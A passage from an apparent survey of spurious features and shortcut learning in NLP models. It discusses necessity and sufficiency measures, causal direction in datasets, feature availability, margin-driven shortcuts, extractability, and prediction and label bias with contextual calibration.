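They put word overlap in the same class. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing the hypothesis to "The teacher paid the doctor" or "The actor liked the doctor" reduces the overlap and makes the label neutral. But overlap isn't sufficient for entailment, since the premise contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" and doesn't entail it.

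So two features can both be spurious under this definition and require opposite behaviour from the model. They also require different tests for reliance. To test whether a model relies on a director's name, researchers can change the name and see whether the prediction changes. This doesn't work for "not", because changing that word should change the prediction. They have to keep the word and vary the text around it, which introduces new difficulties, so the model may fail for reasons other than reliance on "not".

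These classifications hold only on average. "Titanic" is normally irrelevant to the sentiment of a review, but it matters if the reviewer says another film was on a similar level to "Titanic". "Not" has no effect on the label if the premise describes a happy woman and the hypothesis quotes her angrily saying something will not work.

If necessary features are common, it is a mistake to make models invariant to everything that looks spurious. Veitch and colleagues prove a similar result, that the best counterfactually invariant model does not always have the best worst-case performance. This is because a counterfactually invariant model discards every part of the text that Z influences, even a part that helps to predict the label in every setting. Under some further conditions, the best invariant model does have the best worst-case performance if the association is "purely spurious", meaning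 roughly that the part of the text unaffected by Z already contains everything relevant to the label.

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, propose as a compromise that a feature should affect the model's prediction as much as it affects the correct label. Their example is a score such as "8/10" in a film review, which can mislead a model if the rest of the review is clearly negative but can help if the rest is ambiguous. They estimate a feature's true effect on the label as the average change in the label when the feature is added and the rest of the text stays the same.

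An average of this kind works for a score, whose effect is nearly always in the same direction, but not for a negation. In Eisenstein's balanced grammar, changing "is" to "isn't" turns half the reviews from praise to complaint and the rest from complaint to praise. The average effect is zero, so a model could match it by ignoring negation.

### Problems with the definitions

Joshi and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. A feature has zero spuriousness only if its PS is exactly 1, and even "The movie is brilliant" doesn't make a review favourable if the next sentence is "That's what my brother said, and he was wrong". Almost every feature therefore counts as spurious to some degree, much as in *Competency Problems*. They suggest treating a feature as non-spurious in practice if its PS is high, but don't say how high. The useful part of their proposal is PN, which distinguishes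 the director's name from "not".

The formula can also err in the other direction. In Eisenstein's balanced grammar, computing PS for "isn't" and the label "complaint" starts with favourable reviews that don't contain "isn't". These all say "is delicious" or similar, and changing "is" to "isn't" turns every one into a complaint. PS is therefore 1 and spuriousness is 0, even though a model that called every review with "isn't" a complaint would be wrong about half of them. The calculation leaves out the reviews it gets wrong, which say "isn't disappointing", because "is disappointing" was already a complaint. Joshi and colleagues write that a non-spurious feature must be sufficient in any context, but their formula only covers contexts where the label was different before the change. In the invented NLI example the neutral pairs kept PS low, but with only two labels there may be nothing to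 keep it low.

PN also depends on what replaces the feature. Joshi and colleagues substitute a random word that fits the context, which usually changes the meaning. They acknowledge that "An actor paid the doctor" still follows from the premise about the doctor and the actor, though it overlaps with it slightly less. *UNMASK*, by contrast, describes the same features, word overlap and negation, as logically independent of the label in NLI. Its method uses a language model to rewrite sentence pairs to remove the feature without changing the label. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the label.

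These findings are compatible because random replacements often change the label, while a careful editor can often find a replacement that doesn't. Whether a feature is "necessary" therefore depends partly on how the text is edited. The rewrites also have a weakness. *UNMASK* acknowledges that an edit that removes the feature can't hold every other property of the text fixed.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, found a similar dependence when they measured PN and PS on the outputs of current Claude, GPT and Gemini models. They defined PN as the probability that the model's answer changes, whether or not the original answer was correct. In one task, models rated how risky a prompt was and named the factors that had influenced them most. PN for the top factor was 0.71 when the researchers replaced it with something very different, and 0.31 when they replaced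 it with another expression of the same kind of risk. The study also supports treating necessity and sufficiency as separate properties. The researchers ranked each model's named factors by PN and then by PS. Across models, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 in a task about choosing financial advisers, and from 0.38 to 0.87 in the risk-rating task.

Pawar and colleagues could get their counterfactual answers by querying the models again, but to find out how the *correct* label would change, someone has to read and judge each edited example. Joshi and colleagues call this expensive, and Bansal and Sharma say the cost is often prohibitive. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) explains that ordinary, unedited data can't be used to estimate PN and PS unless the label is monotonic in the feature, which means that adding the feature never pushes the label in the opposite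 direction. That assumption may be reasonable for a score like "8/10", but it is false for "not", which turns praise into complaint and complaint into praise.

### Does the text cause the label?

All of this assumes that the text causes the label, so that changing the text can change the label. Eisenstein adopts this assumption for his toy grammar but calls the question of which causes which "somewhat vexed". When a reader labels a review, the text comes first and the label depends on it. But the reviewer may have decided that the meal was bad before writing, in which case the sentiment caused the text.

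Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* that which variable is the cause depends on how people produced the data. The variable that came first is normally the cause, provided that someone produced the other based on it. They classify the sentiment of a review as a cause of its text, contrary to Eisenstein's toy model. In SQuAD, the passages came before the questions, so they treat the answer as the cause of the question. In a dataset that starts from people's search queries, the question causes the answer.

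A single dataset may contain both causal directions. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, compared the star rating of each review with the sentiment of its sentences. If the rating was closer to the average sentiment of all the sentences, they inferred that the writer had weighed things up in the text before choosing a rating. If it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one, they inferred that the writer had reacted first and justified the reaction afterwards. By this measure, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. These percentages are quite speculative, because the method relies on a psychological finding about how people remember experiences, and Lyu and colleagues could not ask the reviewers what they had done.

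The workers who wrote MultiNLI's hypotheses wrote each one to fit a given label, so Veitch and colleagues treat the label as the cause of the text. Joshi and colleagues instead treat words such as "not" as causes of the label. If the label causes the text, deleting "not" afterwards can't change the label, which was settled before the sentence was written, so PN would be zero. PN makes sense only if "label" means the judgement a competent reader would make of the edited sentence. That meaning is also the relevant one for deciding what a model should answer, so Joshi and colleagues can use it however the dataset was made.

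Veitch and colleagues show that the direction of causation still matters for training, because it changes how an invariant model's predictions should relate to Z. If the label causes the text, the predictions should be independent of Z among examples with the same label. If the text causes the label, and a common cause links the label to Z, the predictions should be independent of Z across all examples. A developer can penalise departures from either pattern, but a model generally can't satisfy both. On Amazon reviews where the label had influenced the text, the wrong penalty made BERT more sensitive to changes that shouldn't have mattered. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the feature, the penalty for data in which the label causes the text greatly improved accuracy on the model's worst group of examples, while the other penalty didn't improve it.

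## Shortcuts as learned rules, and why training finds them

A spurious feature does harm only if a model uses it, and that depends on the rule the model has learned. Neither word counts nor a causal analysis of the task can reveal that rule. Geirhos and colleagues regard many failures of deep learning as symptoms of shortcut learning, and they classify the rules a model could learn by how far those rules succeed. Their example is a toy task in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right.

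Their taxonomy starts with every possible rule and narrows in steps:

1. Most rules fail even on the training images. "Answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" is one of them, because the moons are white too.
2. Some rules fit the training images but fail on new images of the same kind. A model that merely memorised every training image would have such a rule. This is called overfitting.
3. Some rules also pass an in-distribution test. In the toy task, one can go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
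4. The intended rule, which goes by shape, still works when the objects move or change size.

A shortcut is a rule that works on new examples similar to the training data but fails when the conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to sort images, and it sorted new ones correctly as long as the objects stayed in their usual corners. When the objects were moved, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned to sort by location. A test that varied only the objects' size would have revealed a rule based on counting pixels, but not one based on location.

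A rule is a shortcut only relative to someone's intention. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in the training images marks shape as the right criterion. If the designer had wanted to sort images by corner, location would be the intended rule and shape would be the shortcut. Similarly, answering "yes" when two sentences share all their words is a reasonable rule for a program that looks for near-copies. It's a shortcut in NLI because the people who set the task wanted to know whether one sentence follows from the other.

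The location of the objects is a spurious feature of this dataset, whichever model is trained on it. Geirhos and colleagues call such a feature a shortcut opportunity. Their network could exploit it because every pixel had its own weights. They note in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it looks for the same patterns all over an image. Whether a model learns a shortcut therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

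A shortcut can use a relevant feature. Image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and a standard one classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Texture is a good clue to what an animal is, but the model ignored the shape. An NLI model that relies only on the word "not" makes the same kind of mistake.

### Predictive features and available features

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels. The simplest reason for a model to use a spurious feature is that the feature lowers this loss by providing information that the model can't get from anything else. Any good statistical method would use such a feature. It's harder to explain why a model relies on a spurious feature when another one predicts the label better.

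Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain this by distinguishing predictivity from availability. A feature's predictivity is the share of training examples whose label it indicates correctly. Its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. (They use "shortcut" for a feature that is more available but less predictive than its rival, and they note that researchers treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as near-synonyms.)

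To vary the two separately, they generated artificial data from a pair of numbers, one for the shortcut feature and one for the "core" feature. Each number tended to be positive for one label and negative for the other. They made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger factor before mixing both into an input of 100 numbers. Because the features were correlated, even the best possible classifier might use the shortcut feature a little, so they subtracted that classifier's reliance on it from the model's. The result, which they call shortcut bias, lies between −1 and 1.

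When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the more available one. They also relied too much on a shortcut feature that was right 85% of the time, when the core feature was right 90% of the time, if the factor setting availability was 64 times as large for the shortcut. The bias grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers, and it was much smaller in linear models, which only compute weighted sums of their inputs.

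Which features are available to a model depends on the form in which it receives the input. If the stars and moons are described by their coordinates, the location rule is fairly complicated, because neither "top or bottom" nor "left or right" predicts the answer on its own. But a network that receives pixels can compute the rule with a single weighted sum, adding up the white pixels in two corners and subtracting those in the other two. Recognising a star by its shape wherever it appears takes more computation.

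Hermann and colleagues found the same bias in image classifiers. They put a circle and a square in each picture and used the colour of each shape as a feature. ResNet-18, a standard vision network, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was more predictive. They also trained the network to classify birds pictured against land or water. It relied on the background more than was justified by how well the background predicted the type of bird. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved the network's performance on birds in unusual surroundings.

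A theorem about very wide two-layer networks supports these experiments. A linear network of this kind has no availability bias, but one with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, is always biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features. The proof uses several approximations, and it establishes the direction of the bias better than its size. None of this evidence comes from language, where it's less obvious what would correspond to a larger circle.

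### A shortcut the model doesn't need

If one feature fully determines the label, a model can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero using that feature alone. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that ordinary training can still produce a model that relies on a shortcut.

An invented example with ten restaurant reviews shows how this can happen. Nine of them either praise pizza or complain about sushi, and the tenth praises sushi. The model receives three numbers for each review, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. It predicts praise if the total is positive and a complaint if it is negative.

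| Review | Dish | Wording | Waiter's name | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises pizza | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Complains about sushi | −10 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Praises sushi (one review) | −10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The review's wording determines the label. The dish predicts the label correctly in nine cases out of ten, but it is represented by larger numbers, which makes it more available to the model. The waiter's name is an accidental detail that appears only in the review where the dish predicts the wrong label.

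A model can get every review right by giving the wording a weight of 1 and the other features a weight of 0. Every total is then 1 or −1, as it should be. But weights of 0.1 for the dish, 0 for the wording and 0.2 for the waiter's name produce the same totals. For the exceptional review, the calculation is −10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.2 = 1. This second model has learned to predict praise from pizza and has memorised the exception. Its weights are also much smaller, with squares that add up to 0.05, compared with 1 for the first model.

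The size of the weights matters because of how training works. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single example with two possible labels is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Here m is the margin, the model's total multiplied by the correct label. A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 and a margin of 5 gives 0.007. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins even after the model gets every answer right. In linear models, training gradually approaches the solution that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given overall size of the weights.

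In the example, that solution has weights of about 0.095 for the dish, 0.048 for the wording and 0.190 for the waiter's name. Its margins are about 4.6 times as large as those of a rule that uses only the wording and has weights of the same overall size. If a new customer praises the sushi and doesn't mention the waiter, the negative contribution from the dish outweighs the positive one from the wording, so the model predicts a complaint.

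Puli and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment. Their shortcut was ten times the scale of the feature that determined the label, and agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. Instead of a waiter's name, each example had 298 random numbers. After training on 1,000 examples, a linear model got all of them right, but it scored below 40% on a test in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training for 50,000 passes through the data didn't help. Researchers often attribute shortcuts to models having more weights than training examples, but this one had 300 weights and 1,000 examples.

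They also prove that such a model will depend more on the shortcut than on the feature that determines the label if the shortcut's scale is large enough, there is enough noise, and exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data. The noise is necessary because, without the waiter's name in the example above, the simplest way to get all ten reviews right is to use the wording and ignore the dish.

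This probably explains why Hermann and colleagues found so little bias in linear models. Their inputs contained only the two features, so the models had no irrelevant details to use for memorising exceptions. Text is full of such details, so Puli and colleagues' set-up is more realistic in this respect.

If large margins are the cause, training that discourages them should reduce reliance on shortcuts. Puli and colleagues tested four loss functions that do this. Their one language dataset consists of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, and toxicity in it is correlated with mentions of certain demographic groups. They grouped the comments by label and by the demographic mentioned, then measured the model's accuracy on its worst group. Accuracy was 60.1% with ordinary training and between 67.8% and 69.9% with the four alternatives. The improvement fits their explanation, but the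 models still misclassified nearly a third of the worst group. It's also doubtful that a comment's text settles whether it's toxic in the way that hair colour in a photograph settles whether someone is blond.

### When the better rule comes too late

A popular explanation of shortcuts is that neural networks learn simple rules before complicated ones. Puli and colleagues object that this describes only the early part of training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the better rule later.

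*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that in one case, learning the simple rule hinders learning the better one. Each input is a list of d values, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, which is the XOR function again. The third value is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a small share λ of the examples. The other values are noise.

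The third value, the spurious feature, predicts the label by itself, so training starts to use it almost at once. Neither the first nor the second value predicts the label alone, so training can strengthen the XOR rule only in units that already happen to respond to the right combination of the two. Early on, the weights for both rules grow by a similar factor at each step, but the spurious feature has a large head start, and the network soon predicts from it alone.

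The next stage of training answers the objection from Puli and colleagues. An example that the network gets confidently right has a loss close to zero and hardly changes the weights. Once the spurious feature is strong enough, nearly all the examples are like this, so little remains to push the network to learn XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar compare this network with one trained without the spurious feature. By the time the second network would have learned XOR, the first is almost always right when the third value matches the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't.

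The proof applies to a network with two layers of weights, ReLU units and small initial weights, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on large batches of fresh examples. It also assumes that exceptions become vanishingly rare as d grows, with λ falling faster than 1/log d. It covers only a limited period of training, so the network might still learn XOR later.

Their simulations suggest that it can if exceptions are common enough. With inputs of 100 values, the weights for the spurious feature first grew and then shrank, and some units learned XOR after about 500 steps. Other units kept the spurious feature. In a simplified calculation for a single unit, the XOR weights grow at the rate

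R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

This is 0.40 if one example in ten is an exception and 0.09 if one in a hundred is. The better rule therefore takes more than four times as long to catch up when exceptions are rarer.

The theorem is about strings of ones and minus ones. It may well be relevant to language, where the meaning of a sentence depends on combinations of words, but a model like BERT has many more layers and has already learned a great deal from text before fine-tuning.

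### Which shortcuts question-answering models learn first

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared shortcuts directly in two language models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. For extractive question answering, they looked at three:

- Position: take the answer from the first sentence of the passage.
- Word matching: take it from the sentence that has the longest run of words in common with the question.
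- Type matching: if the question asks for a person, say, take the only person mentioned.

Both models were trained on questions that all three shortcuts could solve, so the training data did not favour any one shortcut. They were then tested on questions that only one shortcut could solve, and both did best when that shortcut was position. This held on SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, and throughout training. Much of the improvement came in the first several hundred steps.

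The models had also learned shortcuts other than position. They did better on questions where only word matching or only type matching worked than on questions where none of the three shortcuts did. A trained model may therefore combine several shortcuts, and a test for only one of them will miss the others.

Shinoda and colleagues compared two shortcuts for multiple-choice questions. One was to choose the option with the greatest word overlap with the passage and question. The other used the single word in the options most strongly associated with correct answers, which they found with the z-test from *Competency Problems*. In RACE, a set of exam questions, that word was "and". Early in training the models relied more on overlap, but by the end they relied more on the word. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the way these models are built makes overlap easy to detect from the start, whereas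 the models need hundreds of training steps to learn a peculiarity of the dataset.

Shinoda and colleagues used minimum description length to measure how easy each shortcut is to learn. This is the number of bits needed to send someone the correct answers to a list of questions they already have. A model that predicts the answers well makes the message shorter, because an answer to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. An answer with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and an answer with probability 1/16 takes four. They trained a model on a tiny part of the data, used it to encode the next part, retrained it on both, and continued until they had encoded everything. The total number of bits is low if the model learns to predict the answers from few examples.

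They did this for sets of questions on which only one of the shortcuts worked. The results are in thousands of bits:

| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | Position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| NaturalQuestions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| NaturalQuestions | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
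| RACE | Associated word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | Associated word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ReClor | Overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The totals depend on the number of questions, so only figures for the same dataset are comparable. In most cases, the models relied most on the shortcut with the shortest description. RoBERTa on SQuAD was an exception, because it needed fewer bits for word matching than for position but did better on the questions where only position worked. Description length therefore seems to be a useful but imperfect guide to which shortcut a model will rely on.

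### What pretraining makes easy to learn

McCoy and colleagues inferred that BERT had the grammatical information it needed for HANS but didn't use it. Other researchers found more direct evidence that BERT had the information by training small classifiers on its internal representations. These classifiers could tell who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a fine-tuned model would rely on a weak feature when a better one is available. They hypothesised that this depends on how easily the model can extract each feature and how many training examples count against the weak one.

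They measured extractability by description length too, and compared the spurious feature (s) with the "target" feature (t) that determines the label. Their ratio is MDL(s)/MDL(t), where MDL is the description length in bits. A high ratio means the target is relatively easy to extract.

The first experiments used artificial sequences of ten numbers and a small network with no pretraining. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was 1.26, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples had a 2 without a 1. When the target was that the first number equals the last, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training examples had a 2 but different first and last numbers.

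For the language experiments, Lovering and colleagues generated English sentences from templates and fine-tuned models to judge whether they were grammatical. In one case, the target feature was agreement between the verb and its subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the spurious feature, and is ungrammatical. The training set began with 2,000 examples that had either both features or neither. The researchers then added examples with only the spurious feature, and recorded how large a share of the training set these had to make up for the model to reach a near-perfect score.

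Across 20 pairs of features, models needed fewer such examples when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the share of examples needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, T5 learned the right rule even from data in which the two always occurred together. Both models could learn every target when no spurious feature competed with it. An easier feature can therefore keep a model from learning to use a harder one, and fine-tuning may fail to bring out knowledge that the model has.

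This gives a plausible explanation of BERT's results on HANS. Overlap may be easier to extract than grammatical roles, and only about 0.07% of MultiNLI's training pairs contradict the overlap rule, which is less than the smallest nonzero share that Lovering and colleagues tested. The comparison is loose, since their spurious features occurred in at least half of the training sentences, while complete overlap is rare in MultiNLI.

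Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Their language experiments are also somewhat circular. They estimated the extractability of the target feature by training a model to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. A model that finds this difficult will naturally need more sentences with only the spurious feature before it stops misjudging them. They did check on the artificial data that this method gives similar estimates to a more direct one.

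Shinoda and colleagues expected a similar pattern in question answering, but their results seem to show the opposite. They varied the share of BERT's training questions on which a shortcut failed, and looked for the share at which BERT did equally well whether or not the shortcut worked. That share was 70% for position, 80% for the associated word and 90% for overlap. For word matching and type matching, questions where the shortcut worked remained easier at almost every share. So the shortcuts that are easiest to learn needed the fewest counterexamples.

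The two studies use different criteria, which may account for the conflict. Equal scores are a sign that a model doesn't use the shortcut only if the two groups of questions are otherwise equally difficult. That is fairly plausible for position, since a question isn't much harder merely because its answer comes in the third sentence. It's much less plausible for word matching, because even a model that never matched words would probably do worse when the answer is in a sentence that hardly resembles the question. Some of the gap that Shinoda and colleagues attribute to the shortcut may therefore be due to the questions' difficulty.

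All these models date from 2020 or earlier, and the experiments fine-tune them on labelled examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that extending it to prompts is harder.

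## Prediction bias: a gap in performance or a leaning in the answers

Researchers use the word "bias" for two different things, and a model can have either without the other. One is a gap in accuracy between two groups of questions. The other is a leaning towards certain answers regardless of the question, such as choosing option A too often.

Mikula and colleagues define prediction bias as neither of these. On their definition it is a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Nobody can read reliance directly off a trained model, so they measure a gap in accuracy instead. Their procedure has four steps:

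1. Write a program that computes the suspected feature for every test question, for instance the number of words between the answer and the nearest word from the question.
2. Choose a threshold and split the questions into two groups. For word distance the threshold was 7, and the group on which BERT did worse had 1,651 of SQuAD's 10,570 validation questions.
3. Draw 800 questions at random from each group, record how often the model's answer exactly matches the reference answer, and repeat this 100 times.
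4. Find the range that contains the middle 95% of each group's scores. Subtract the top of the worse group's range from the bottom of the better group's. If the ranges overlap, the result is zero.

Suppose a model gets 84% right when the answer is near the question's words (range 81 to 87) and 70% right when it is far away (range 67 to 73). Prediction bias is deliberately cautious: it is the gap between the bottom of the higher range and the top of the lower one, so here it is 81 − 73 = 8 points rather than 14. Each of these two bounds has a 97.5% chance of holding, so the probability that the true gap is at least 8 points is 0.975 × 0.975, or about 95%.

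With 800 questions and an accuracy around 80%, each range extends nearly three points in each direction, so an observed gap of five points counts as zero. A prediction bias of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model does equally well on both groups.

### What else can produce a gap

A model may score lower on one group of questions because those questions are harder for everyone, and not because it relies on a spurious feature. SQuAD's validation questions have answers from three people, so Mikula and colleagues computed the same gap for humans by scoring the annotators against each other. They report the smallest human gap they found. The table gives the results in percentage points for humans and four of the seven models. BERT-base and RoBERTa-large were fine-tuned on SQuAD, and the other two answered from a prompt.

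| Feature | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | T0 | Flan-T5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 12.5 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Distance from the answer to the nearest question word | 8.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Similarity in wording between question and answer | 2.6 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Number of names in the passage of the type asked for | 2.5 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
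| Number of words the question shares with the passage | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Position of the answer relative to the question's subject | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentence in which the answer appears | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Earlier researchers had suggested five of these features. The number of names and the position of the subject were new.

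Answer length produces by far the largest gap in every model, but the human gap is larger than BERT's. Mikula and colleagues suggest that it's harder to tell exactly where a long answer begins and ends, and they conclude that most models depend on answer length about as much as people do. Word distance is a much better candidate for the worst of the seven shortcuts, since it makes almost no difference to people but a large one to BERT.

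Even so, the difference between a model's gap and the human gap doesn't measure reliance alone, because people and models may find different things hard. A model that didn't use nearby words as a shortcut might still miss a relation spanning twenty words that a person would catch. Its gap would then come from a lack of ability. Choosing the smallest human gap also makes people look as unaffected as possible.

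The zeros for the answer's sentence are surprising, because Shinoda and colleagues found that models learned the position shortcut more readily than any other. But they trained their models only on questions that the shortcut solved. SQuAD as a whole contains many questions that it doesn't solve, and these may stop a model from relying on the shortcut or make its effect too small for this measure to detect.

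A model can also reduce its gap by getting worse. If the model in the invented case fell from 84% to 76% on the near answers and stayed at 70% on the far ones, its prediction bias would drop from 8 points to zero, even though it answered no additional questions correctly. Mikula and colleagues acknowledge this, advise against using the measure alone, and report each model's accuracy on its worse group next to the gap.

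Mikula and colleagues chose the threshold by trying many and keeping the one that gave the largest gap in BERT-base's results on the same validation questions. Searching for a maximum tends to pick up chance differences, which the 95% figure doesn't allow for, and here it could make BERT look worse than the models whose results weren't used in the search. The effect is probably small, given how many questions there are. Mikula and colleagues say the search isn't guaranteed to find the largest possible gap, so the measure gives only a lower bound. They also warn against ranking features whose values are close.

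### Pretraining and training data

Mikula and colleagues conclude that more pretraining data and larger models tend to reduce reliance on these features. The average gap was 4.0 points for BERT-base, 3.5 for RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on more text, and 2.8 for RoBERTa-large. T0 and Flan-T5 were both trained on many tasks, but their average gaps were 5.1 and 2.3 points, so that kind of training doesn't reliably help. Flan-T5's gap may be smaller because it was trained on SQuAD itself and T0 was not.

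The conclusion about larger models depends on measuring the gap as a difference in accuracy rather than a ratio of error rates. RoBERTa-large makes fewer mistakes of every kind, which shrinks any difference between groups. For word distance, adding the gap to the accuracy on the worse group implies error rates of about 29% on far answers and 21% on near ones for BERT-base, and about 18% and 13% for RoBERTa-large. Both models' error rates are roughly 1.4 times as high when the answer is far away. By this ratio, the larger model is more accurate but no less sensitive to distance. Flan-T5's ratio is only about 1.1, so it improves on both measures.

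The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on four datasets and tested each version on SQuAD, using the same groups as before. AdversarialQA consists of questions that people wrote to fool a model. NaturalQuestions comes from people's search queries, and TriviaQA comes from quizzes.

| Feature | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 10.9 | 12.4 | 8.2 | 43.2 |
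| Distance to the nearest question word | 4.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Similarity in wording | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Number of names | 0.9 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Number of shared words | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

Every gap that appeared after training on SQuAD also appeared after training on at least one of the other datasets. Mikula and colleagues take this as evidence that the datasets share spurious features. Shared features would help explain why some debiasing methods raised out-of-distribution scores while widening the gap.

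The AdversarialQA column is the best evidence that the gap does not arise only because some questions are harder for models. All four versions answered the same SQuAD questions, so harder questions could explain a gap that appears whatever the training data. But the effect of difficulty alone would not change with the training data, and in this column the gap for word distance falls from 4.8 points to 1.7, and the ratio of errors from about 1.4 to 1.1.

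TriviaQA's 43.2-point gap for answer length probably has a different cause. The TriviaQA version of the model got only 21% of the long answers right. Quiz answers are mostly short names, so the model may have learned to give short answers to everything. If so, a leaning in its answers produced the gap.

### Measuring a leaning with an empty question

Label bias is a leaning towards certain answers that doesn't depend on the input. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found three causes of it in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which they prompted with a few solved examples.

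Majority-label bias is a tendency to repeat whichever label is most common among the examples in the prompt. Given a single example, GPT-3 often repeated that example's label. On a topic-classification task, the accuracy of the smallest version tested fell from 36% with no examples to 26% with one.

Recency bias is a model's tendency to favour labels near the end of the prompt. When the prompt gave three favourable reviews followed by an unfavourable one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews unfavourable, so the position of the last label had more influence than the majority label.

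Common-token bias is a model's tendency to choose labels whose names were frequent in its original training text. A token is a word or part of a word that the model processes as one unit. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose a label more often when the label's name was more common on the web, with a correlation of 0.67.

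These leanings can make a good classifier look poor. With one prompt for film reviews, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being favourable, including many that weren't, but it still gave the favourable ones higher probabilities than the rest. When the researchers counted a review as favourable only above 68%, instead of above 50%, the model was right 94% of the time.

Finding that cut-off required labelled reviews. Zhao and colleagues estimated the leaning without labelled reviews by replacing the review with a content-free input, "N/A". A model with no leaning should give "favourable" a probability of 50% for this input. GPT-3 gave it 61.8% when the prompt contained two solved examples, one favourable and one not.

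Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input:

q(y) ∝ p(y | x) / p(y | "N/A").

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "favourable" a probability of 0.55 for a real review. Dividing gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for favourable and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for unfavourable, which rescale to 0.43 and 0.57, so the answer changes to "unfavourable". With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "favourable" from 50% to 61.8%.

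Calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on news topics from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt had no examples. It made no difference to the same model on RTE, an NLI dataset. The results also depend on the dummy input. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the dummy, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." Apparently no string is entirely free of content, so Zhao and colleagues averaged over three dummy inputs.

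Batch calibration, which *TriCalRAG* (2026) uses alongside the original method, estimates the leaning from the model's average prediction over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs instead of dummy inputs. But if most of the inputs really are favourable, the average will reflect that too, and the correction may remove a leaning that was accurate.

Models also tend to give lower probabilities to labels with more tokens, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) found that models treated labels of different lengths inconsistently even after the standard adjustment for length. Calibrating each label as a whole improved the F1 score by up to 10%.

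### Option A

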